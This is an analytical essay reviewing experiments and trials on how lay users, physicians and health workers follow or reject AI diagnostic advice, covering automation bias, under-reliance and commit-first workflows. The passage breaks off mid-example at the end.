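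Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. Some people judged each photograph alone before they saw the AI's output, and others saw the output from the start. Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, but the change depended heavily on whether the AI was right:

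| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a report on the published article, gives the same figures for written explanations and the same 14.6-point loss for the bare prediction.

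Written explanations therefore strengthened the effect of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The 6.5-point difference between text and the bare prediction on wrong advice could, on its own, be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why text widened the gap between right and wrong advice. On average, text would still beat the bare prediction unless the AI was wrong on more than about 42% of images.

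Nearly all of that average improvement came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by 11.1 points, so the AI mostly spared people unnecessary worry. Accuracy on melanomas, the cases that matter most to a patient, rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay users gained about 11 points more from text than from heatmaps, and 9 points more than from similar images. They evidently accepted text that a dermatologist would have found unhelpful. When the AI was wrong, text also weakened the link between lay users' confidence and their accuracy.

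The way the researchers produced the text may have made it more persuasive than a typical chatbot's answer. A separate network chose each diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, then wrote reasons for it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers instructed GPT-4V to list only signs it was certain of and nothing else. For one harmless but irregular mole, it supported a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by noting that the mole's two halves didn't match. That description was fair, and a lay user had little reason to doubt the conclusion. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

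### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. When it was wrong, no display changed the physicians' accuracy by more than about two points. Xu and colleagues concluded that physicians are resilient to wrong advice. Zewe reported in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician who already has a diagnosis in mind can catch a bad explanation.

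Without AI, these physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, according to the preprint. Each physician saw two or three images that the AI got wrong, so at that rate fewer than one in three would have had any correct diagnosis on those images for the AI's errors to change.

Lay users who read wrong text lost 21.1 points from a starting accuracy of about 70%, or roughly 30% of their right answers. (This assumes that they started at about the same level on the images that the AI got wrong.) Physicians who were just as easily misled would have lost about 3.5 points:

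0.30 × 11.5 ≈ 3.5

The experiment could hardly have detected such a drop. For cases where the advice was wrong, the comparison between text and the prediction alone had a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction, which is more than the physicians' starting accuracy.

Accuracy also doesn't capture the most common way wrong advice could have influenced these physicians. If a physician mistook a lymphoma for psoriasis and then switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis of eczema, the score did not change because both answers were wrong. The researchers could find such cases by counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. These switches matter for patients too, since one wrong diagnosis may lead to a biopsy and another to a skin cream.

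The physicians often did not put the AI's correct diagnosis first either. Their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time with AI, far below the AI's accuracy. At least one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time, up from 16.1%. Many therefore added the AI's suggestion to their list but put their own idea first. This could reflect careful judgement, but physicians who were reluctant to change their first answer for any reason would also look resilient.

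Researchers could separate these explanations by using images that physicians diagnose correctly about 70% of the time without help. Wrong advice lowered physicians' scores in the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues and in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

The evidence is better that text improved the physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A high correlation doesn't guarantee good calibration, since physicians could be surer on the cases they got right and still be too sure overall. Text gave the smallest gain in accuracy (17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone), but that difference could be due to chance.

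Specialists may make better use of explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared how 76 dermatologists performed when they saw only an AI's predictions and when they also saw its explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations. Even so, 20 did worse, 34 did better and 22 did not change.

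### Medical students and the measure of deference

The two tasks were so different that comparing lay users directly with physicians can't isolate the effect of medical training. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. After adjustment, students were 6.7 points more likely than physicians to be deferential. Among students and physicians together, those with more knowledge of skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those with less.

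Despite its name, the measure depends heavily on skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 70% to 78% chance of getting all of the two or three relevant images wrong and so being counted as deferential. For a lay user who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time, the chance would be only about 9%. The students may have followed the AI more than the physicians did, or they may just have known less dermatology.

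The definition also partly explains a finding that Zewe highlights, that the most deferential users did worst without AI. Deferential lay users were right 65.8% of the time alone, compared with 72.5% for the others. More skilled people are more likely to be right on a case the AI gets wrong, and so less likely to be classed as deferential.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

In the preprint, Xu and colleagues used the same measure to test the order of presentation. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's written explanation before giving their own answer. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 19 physicians, so the difference is three or four people. After adjustment for age, knowledge and other factors, it shrank to 12 points, which could easily be due to chance.

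In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu describes deference among physicians who saw text first as "particularly strong". The direction is plausible and fits what psychologists know about anchoring. In seven of the eight comparisons across lay users and physicians, people who saw the AI first deferred more often. The exception was physicians who saw only the prediction, for whom order made almost no difference. None of the eight differences was statistically significant on its own.

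Final accuracy did not differ clearly between the two orders in either group. The conditions also differed in more than order, because people who answered first gave their final answer with the AI's output on the screen, whereas those who saw the AI first reconsidered after the researchers had hidden it. The preprint's claim of "clear evidence" for letting clinicians decide first is too strong for these data.

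### Physicians with more than ten years' practice

In the chatbot trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with more than ten years' practice were reportedly more vulnerable to the planted errors. Possible reasons are that older physicians had used chatbots less, and that physicians who had worked for years in one specialty had forgotten much of the general medicine that written cases test.

However, a trial of 44 people can hardly measure such a difference. The planted errors lowered scores by 14.0 points, with a margin of about 5.7 points either way. If half of the physicians had more than ten years' practice, the trial would have had about 11 of them with flawed advice and 11 with sound advice. The margin for the difference between long-serving and newer physicians would then be twice as large:

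5.7 × √2 × √2 = 11.4 points

The first √2 arises because each subgroup has half as many people, and the second because the comparison combines the uncertainty of two subgroups. The errors could have lowered newer physicians' scores by 9 points and long-serving physicians' scores by 19, and the trial still couldn't have distinguished that 10-point difference from chance. If only ten of the 44 had practised for more than ten years, the margin of error would be nearly 14 points, as large as the main effect.

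Subgroup differences can also easily appear by chance. Researchers who compare five pairs of subgroups, such as older and younger or male and female, have about a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even when none exists. Researchers cannot randomly assign years of practice, so a real difference between more and less experienced clinicians might come from age, specialty or familiarity with chatbots.

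In most other experiments, more experienced participants were less swayed by the AI, or there was no clear pattern. More experienced readers resisted wrong ratings better in the mammography experiment, and more experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less in the study by Rosbach and colleagues. In the data from Xu and colleagues, participants with 10 to 20 years' experience were less often deferential than those with one to three, but those with more than 20 years were not clearly different. Columbia DBMI reports that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the preprint shows no steady trend.

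Years of practice are a poor measure of skill at a particular task. A radiologist who has read mammograms for twenty years has had thousands of chances to learn what a harmless lump looks like. A family doctor who has practised for just as long may have seen only two cases of skin lymphoma and may not have recognised either.

### Knowing how AI fails

Knowledge of AI has been tested less than skill or experience. The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't show whether training helped, because all the physicians had received it. Xu and colleagues asked lay users about their "human-AI collaboration experience", but most of the questions were about trust, such as whether the AI system was reliable. People with higher scores were more often deferential. This fits the possibility that physicians' high ratings of their own AI knowledge in the X-ray experiment partly reflected a greater willingness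 to agree with the AI.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes also doesn't enable a user to tell which answer is wrong. A software engineer may understand how a network produces a heatmap and still be unable to tell a melanoma from a mole. But more specific knowledge could help a non-specialist. A physician who knows that developers tuned a lung-nodule model at cancer centres can doubt its 87% figure without interpreting the scan.

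### Why weaker readers miss more of the AI's mistakes

Much of the knowledge that lets someone make a diagnosis also lets them notice a wrong one. A simple calculation of the consequence assumes that an AI is right 85% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. It also assumes that people trust their own answer when they know it and follow the AI when they don't.

| User | Knows the answer alone | Right with AI | Gain | AI errors accepted |
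|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 points | 10% |
| Non-specialist | 50% | 92.5% | 42.5 points | 50% |
| Lay user | 10% | 86.5% | 76.5 points | 90% |

For the non-specialist, the second column is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.925. The lay user gains the most from the AI but also accepts nine times as many of its errors as the specialist does. This is because the lay user has little to check the AI's answer against, not because they are careless or irrational.

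The results for lay users fit this pattern. Those whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential gained about 9 points from the AI, while the others gained about 4. Someone who copied every AI answer would have been right on 83.3% of the images, compared with the actual average of 75.8%. Deferring was therefore a good strategy on average, but it would lead a user to miss a melanoma whenever the AI mistook one for a mole.

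Real users may do worse than the table suggests, because people can overestimate how much they know. Lay users with experience of skin disease were 6.7 points more confident than the others but no more accurate. Physicians with more knowledge of skin disease were 13.7 points more confident than other physicians but only 4.3 points more accurate, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Such people might override the AI when it is right, or feel sure they have checked an answer they can't really judge.

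An AI's explanation can worsen automation bias in lay users. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence. A lay user who reads that a mole has an irregular border may then see the border as irregular. Some then visit a doctor, who has to make the diagnosis and, if the AI was wrong, also persuade the patient to give up the AI's diagnosis.

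The AI may also make its mistakes on the cases that non-specialists find hardest to recognise as unusual. Xu and colleagues judged from examples in their data that the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, and worse when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. Recognising an unusual rash takes experience of many ordinary ones, which non-specialists are less likely to have.

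But non-specialists in a clinic have information that the participants in these experiments lacked. The primary care physicians saw only a photograph, with no history or examination. A family doctor who can't identify the rash of Lyme disease by sight can still ask about a recent tick bite. The general physician with the lung scan may be unable to judge the nodule's edge, but could look for an old scan report showing that the nodule was the same size five years earlier.

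## Appropriate reliance and the cost of ignoring correct advice

A general physician has good reason to override software that labels a lung nodule as cancer if an old report shows the nodule hasn't grown in five years, but a physician who overrides it on a hunch may be discarding correct advice. Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice mostly measure the harm from following bad advice, but rejecting correct advice can harm a patient just as badly.

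### Counting both kinds of mistake

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose that a clinician working alone answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 70% of cases, and an AI does so in 90%. With the AI's advice, the clinician's final answers in 100 cases might look like this:

| | Advice followed | Advice rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
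| AI right | 82 (appropriate) | 8 (under-reliance) | 90 |
| AI wrong | 5 (over-reliance) | 5 (appropriate) | 10 |

"Followed" here means that the clinician's final answer matched the AI's, whatever the reason. The clinician gets 87 cases right with the AI, which is 17 more than without it but three fewer than the AI would get right alone.

A clinician who always followed the AI would get 90 answers right and accept all ten of its errors. To do better, the clinician has to tell the AI's errors from its correct answers. Overriding wrong advice adds a right answer and overriding right advice removes one, so overrides increase the number of right answers only if more than half of them are correct. In the table, five of the 13 overrides are correct.

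That standard is hard to meet when the AI is much stronger. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 34 of the 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 27 of those. The clinician's results depend on how they handle these disagreements:

| Policy | Right answers | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 70 | 3 | 27 |
| Override often | 87 | 5 | 8 |
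| Always follow | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Override more selectively | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| Override only when the AI is wrong | 97 | 3 | 0 |

Even the clinician who ignores the AI is wrong in three of the cases where the AI is wrong. If a researcher counted only how often clinicians followed wrong advice, ignoring the AI would score as well as the perfect policy in the last row, even though ignoring it leads to 27 more mistakes.

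People don't have to be as good as the AI to improve on it. In a question-answering experiment outside medicine, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The people alone answered little more than a third correctly, and picking the team's best AI for each question would have given about three-quarters. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI responses, so the people contributed mainly by recognising good answers that they often couldn't have produced. Physicians may find it harder to recognise a correct reading of a scan than a correct answer to a quiz question.

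### A bias or a reasonable policy

Following wrong advice can be a good decision with a bad result. If the clinician and the AI err independently and both possible mistakes are equally serious, the clinician should override the AI only when their own chance of being right is higher than the AI's. A physician who is 70% sure that a nodule is benign, and whose judgement is well calibrated, has only a 21% chance of being right once an AI with 90% accuracy disagrees. A physician who has seen the old report and is justifiably 95% sure has a much better chance:

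(0.95 × 0.1) ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

If both physicians accept the AI's diagnosis and it is wrong, the first followed a sensible policy and the second showed automation bias. Their final answers are identical, so a researcher can tell them apart only by finding out what each knew beforehand. A physician who could have found the report in two minutes but didn't look is closer to the second.

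The threshold for following AI advice shifts when one mistake is much worse than the other. Because a missed cancer could kill, a physician may reasonably order another scan for a nodule that the software flags, even if the flag is probably false, and may decline to rely on a negative result that is probably correct.

Accepting every AI result can be reasonable for one clinician and still leave a hospital without a safeguard. If an urgent care nurse can't judge an X-ray and sensibly accepts every result from fracture-detection software, they will catch none of its errors, and the hospital has to depend on the radiologist's later report.

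### Radiologists who discounted the AI

In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy and 90% on another, but its assistance did not improve their performance on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports these results in its summary of a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study. Rajpurkar attributed the lack of improvement to automation neglect, meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved.

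For example, a radiologist might put the chance of pneumonia at 30% before an independent AI with 90% accuracy reports pneumonia. The AI's report should multiply the odds by nine, from 3:7 to 27:7, or a probability of 79%. A radiologist who gave this evidence half its proper weight would multiply the odds by only three (the square root of nine) and reach 56%. A clinician who treats patients only when the probability is above 60% would then withhold treatment that the evidence supported.

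Radiologists who ignored the AI would have been neither helped nor harmed by it, so neglect can't be the whole explanation. Rajpurkar reported that assistance worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI confident, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* likewise describes research in which AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. Substantial over-reliance and under-reliance can therefore average out to zero effect.

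In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans from 50 patients. Each participant judged every case in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) reduced diagnostic performance more than accepting incorrect advice (over-reliance). Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

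This result may be partly due to how often the AI was right. In the first table above, the clinician rejects only 9% of the correct advice and follows half of the wrong advice. Yet the clinician loses eight right answers by rejecting correct advice and only two by following wrong advice, because they would have made the other three errors alone. Under-reliance can therefore cause more errors overall than over-reliance, even among people who are easily misled. The participants in the head CT study also had a mean age of 28.5, so its results mainly describe doctors early in their careers.

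Participants in the study also tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain, which is harder to explain because an uncertain physician has the most to gain from a good adviser. Difficult scans might have caused both the uncertainty and the rejection, if participants couldn't see what the AI had found and so didn't believe it.

### Physicians who scored below the model

The trial by Goh and colleagues has become the standard example of physicians failing to benefit from an AI model that outperformed them. It ran in late 2023 with GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The 26 senior doctors and 24 residents had an hour for up to six written cases. The plausible effect of access to the model ranged from a loss of four points to a gain of eight. GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians who worked without it, by a plausible range of 2 to 30 points. Epocrates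 reports a median score of 92% for the model alone and 76% for the physicians who used it.

These scores don't measure how often the physicians rejected correct advice. The physicians may have asked the model narrow questions and never seen its full answer. The graders also gave credit for listing next steps and the evidence for and against each diagnosis, so a model that writes everything down may score higher than a physician who leaves out obvious steps.

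In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians advised on clinical consultations with help from a GPT-5.4 assistant. They improved modestly but still did worse than leading models alone. The researchers reviewed the chat transcripts and found that the physicians had left many of the assistant's appropriate recommendations out of their answers. If the physicians had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than the assistant. The physicians had evidently thought of useful things that the assistant missed, so copying its answers would not have been the best policy either.

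Physicians sometimes benefit more. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a 2025 trial in which physicians with access to a chatbot did better on several patient-care tasks than those without one and spent more time on the cases.

### Better than clinicians, worse than the best partner

Reviews that combine many experiments have found a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI in all fields. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

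That second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the human checks of the agents' work were small. But the same researchers found much the same pattern in a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger than the AI, and fell 0.54 short when the AI was stronger. A person who is weaker than the AI can still improve the result, but only by recognizing when to intervene.

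In *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in health care. He reports that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* attributes an analysis of 52 studies, apparently the same one, to Liu and colleagues, who also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed the case to the other. Medical Economics dates what is probably the same review to 2025 and quotes its conclusion that the teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better partner.

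Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A hospital that will employ the physician in any case needs to know whether adding the software improves on the physician alone, and here it does, by seven points. The comparison with whichever of the two performs better alone matters if somebody proposes to let the software work unsupervised. Medical Economics describes an argument for doing so, which is that once an AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make the results worse.

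This argument assumes that the AI would keep its advantage in ordinary practice. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, in which nearly half used questions like those in medical exams and only 5% used real patient data. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that physicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, but they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

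### From the laboratory to the clinic

Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice and how often they ignore correct advice. Frequent planted errors can make participants unusually suspicious of the AI, and those who know they are being watched may check more carefully than usual. But participants may also take less care than they would over a real diagnosis, because their mistakes won't harm a patient.

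Rare errors may also be harder to notice, because a radiologist who has seen 200 correct results in a row has had little practice at recognising the software's mistakes and little reason to look for them. Experiments in which a third of the advice is wrong can't test this.

When an AI is rarely wrong, readers can miss a larger share of its errors and still accept fewer in total. Suppose that 30% of an AI's advice is wrong in an experiment and readers accept half of those errors. They will accept 15 errors per 100 cases. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases at a hospital, and the same readers become much less watchful and accept nine errors out of ten, they will accept 1.8 per 100. Their chance of catching any particular error has fallen from 50% to 10%, which is terrible for the patient concerned, but fewer patients are affected overall. The AI is also correct in 98 of every 100 cases at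 the hospital, so even modest distrust could lead staff to do more harm by rejecting correct advice than by accepting errors.

To learn which of these effects matters most, researchers have to follow clinicians at work and measure patient outcomes, but few have done so. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most measured short-term task performance instead.

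### Breast screening with fewer readers

Sánchez considers the evidence of benefit strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. The Swedish MASAI trial is especially informative because it relied heavily on the software. Conti, Capetti and colleagues explain in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists, the standard arrangement, while the rest went to one. The radiologists read each mammogram first without the software's marks and then with any it had made.

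This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It also left no second radiologist to catch a cancer that both the software and the single reader had missed. Even so, the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise, and AI-supported screening caught a larger share of cancers with no loss of specificity.

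The trial tested the AI's marks together with sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it's unclear how many correct marks the radiologists dismissed.

Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients. In an early analysis of about 80,000 women, screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other group. Of the 41 extra cancers, 22 were in situ (they had not spread into the surrounding tissue), and some of these might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a more favourable account of the later results, in which most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. Conti and colleagues caution that better detection does not always reduce recurrence or deaths.

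In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion. The AI acted as an independent third reader and could send a suspicious case to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this was an improvement on conventional reading. The radiologists could rely too much or too little on the AI's opinion only during the discussion, when they first saw it.

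### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial of a language model across the whole range of patients' complaints in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a physician, to use electronic records with or without AI Consult. This tool used GPT-4o to check their notes and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which a yellow box prompted an officer to check the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur that she says she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

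Family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits and judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. But the treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death.

WEMU reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures with AI after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, but the decrease was not statistically significant. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment is reasonable because the researchers randomly assigned staff rather than patients, and some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. Without it, though, the failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

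The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which would have required the tool to prevent half of all failures. But many failures have causes that no advice during a consultation could remove. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The clinical officers may also have wasted much of the advice. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Across all 1,000 alerts, the officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers judged 716 of these responses unjustified. They rated only 42 alerts as unsafe to any degree, so most of the 716 must have been failures to make full use of acceptable advice rather than cases of following dangerous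 advice.

In an earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, according to Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*. Two patients died whose deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts, and in one case they had ignored several red ones. Alert fatigue may have contributed, but *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found that some clinicians in the same network bypassed the tool because they felt confident managing the complaint themselves.

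### When more reliance would help only a little

The Kenyan reviewers judged the advice from written records, which can miss what a clinician sees in the room. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients, drafted a care plan for each and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined each patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and later compared the two plans without being told which was which.

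The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians saw little improvement. The share of plans that lacked a necessary drug fell by 2.5 percentage points from about 38%. Diagnoses did not improve, and the number of unhelpful tests rose slightly.

For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also assessed the plans from the written notes. They found that the share of plans with errors fell by 15.8 percentage points after the model's feedback, while the physicians who had met those patients found a drop of only 3.6 points, which could be chance. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, particularly from high blood pressure, or the model may have improved the notes more than the care. The second explanation would also be a reason for caution about the better diagnoses and plans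 in Kenya.

Abaluck and colleagues then used another language model to classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. The health workers received an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. The published averages imply that the health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. They could barely tell the two apart, even though their training had told them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed.

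If the health workers had followed all the advice, each plan would have gained about 1.2 more changes towards the physician's plan and 0.9 more away from it. Whether that would have helped patients depends on which changes mattered most, since adding a missing blood pressure drug matters much more than avoiding one unnecessary urine test. Although the health workers left about two-thirds of the advice unused, following all of it would have been a far worse trade-off than following the AI with 90% accuracy in the example above.

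## Interface changes meant to reduce over-reliance

The community health workers in Nigeria followed about a third of the language model's recommendations, whether or not these were helpful. A warning that halved that share would have reduced over-reliance, but the health workers would also have followed only half as much of the good advice. Designers therefore need to know how a change affects clinicians' use of both correct and wrong advice, and how often the AI gives each.

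Suppose a new display makes physicians 20 percentage points more accurate when the AI is wrong, because they catch more of its errors, and 5 points less accurate when it is right, because they reject some good advice. The display raises average accuracy only if the AI is wrong often enough:

break-even error rate = loss on correct advice ÷ (loss on correct advice + gain on wrong advice) = 5 ÷ (5 + 20) = 20%

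If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the same display would lower average accuracy by almost four percentage points. A hospital might still want the display if the errors it prevents are much more dangerous than the ones it causes.

### Answering before the AI does

In a commit-first workflow, the clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI's. This is meant to prevent the clinician from anchoring on the AI's answer.

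Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept AI advice. The 199 participants were lay users who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary displays, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the other three designs, participants had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

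When the AI was wrong, participants chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time with the ordinary displays and 48% with the slower ones. The published averages also allow an estimate of what happened when it was right, because a quarter of its suggestions were wrong:

| Display | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Right ingredient, AI right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
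| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Ordinary | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Slower | 57% | 27% | 67% |

The slower designs raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, so they improve average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The AI was wrong 25% of the time, close to that threshold, so average accuracy hardly changed. The 5-point loss is calculated from rounded averages and could be due to chance, but even a small loss on correct advice matters when most advice is correct.

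The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that committing to an answer first works better than a simple delay. Participants rated the slower designs as more complex. Participants who liked and trusted a display more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so if a hospital lets clinicians choose the display they like best, they may choose the one that reduces over-reliance least.

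Specialists respond differently from lay users, and Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 of them. These were veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of finding in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. On the findings that experts are most likely to agree about, their accuracy was:

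| AI's output | Shown from the start | Shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, committing first would raise average accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, but the AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which the AI disagreed with them. Much of the advice they rejected was probably good. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, and their final answers differed from the AI's on about 11%. The AI must therefore have been right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements:

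(11 + 4) ÷ 2 = 7.5 and 7.5 ÷ 11 ≈ 68%

The researchers counted the majority opinion of at least ten other radiologists as the correct answer, and they had chosen the images partly because experts disagreed about them, so some of the rejected advice was debatable. But the radiologists who committed to an answer first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Writing an answer down may have made them more confident in it. If so, the workflow would reduce automation bias but cause some overconfidence.

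Clinicians don't always defend their first answer. In the mammogram experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, wrong AI ratings swayed the radiologists almost as often when shown after they had answered as when shown before. Radiologists may find it easier to change a BI-RADS rating to the neighbouring category than to accept that they missed a finding altogether.

### The trial in which order made little difference

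*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the workflow with a language model. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a collaborator. One group of 27 saw the model's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their own first and then pasted it into the chat along with the case. The model could also compare the two analyses, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

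Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85% on average, and those who committed to their own answers first scored 82%. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the output, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point gap between the groups could be due to chance, with a plausible range from 1.7 points in favour of committing first to 7.6 points against it. The researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

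This is some evidence that committing first gives up part of the benefit of a good AI. It is poor evidence on whether committing first protects physicians from a bad one, because the model's output was mostly right and an average score mixes its good and bad advice. Suppose that physicians who see the AI first are right in 95% of cases when its advice is right and 40% when it is wrong, while those who commit first are right in 92% and 55%:

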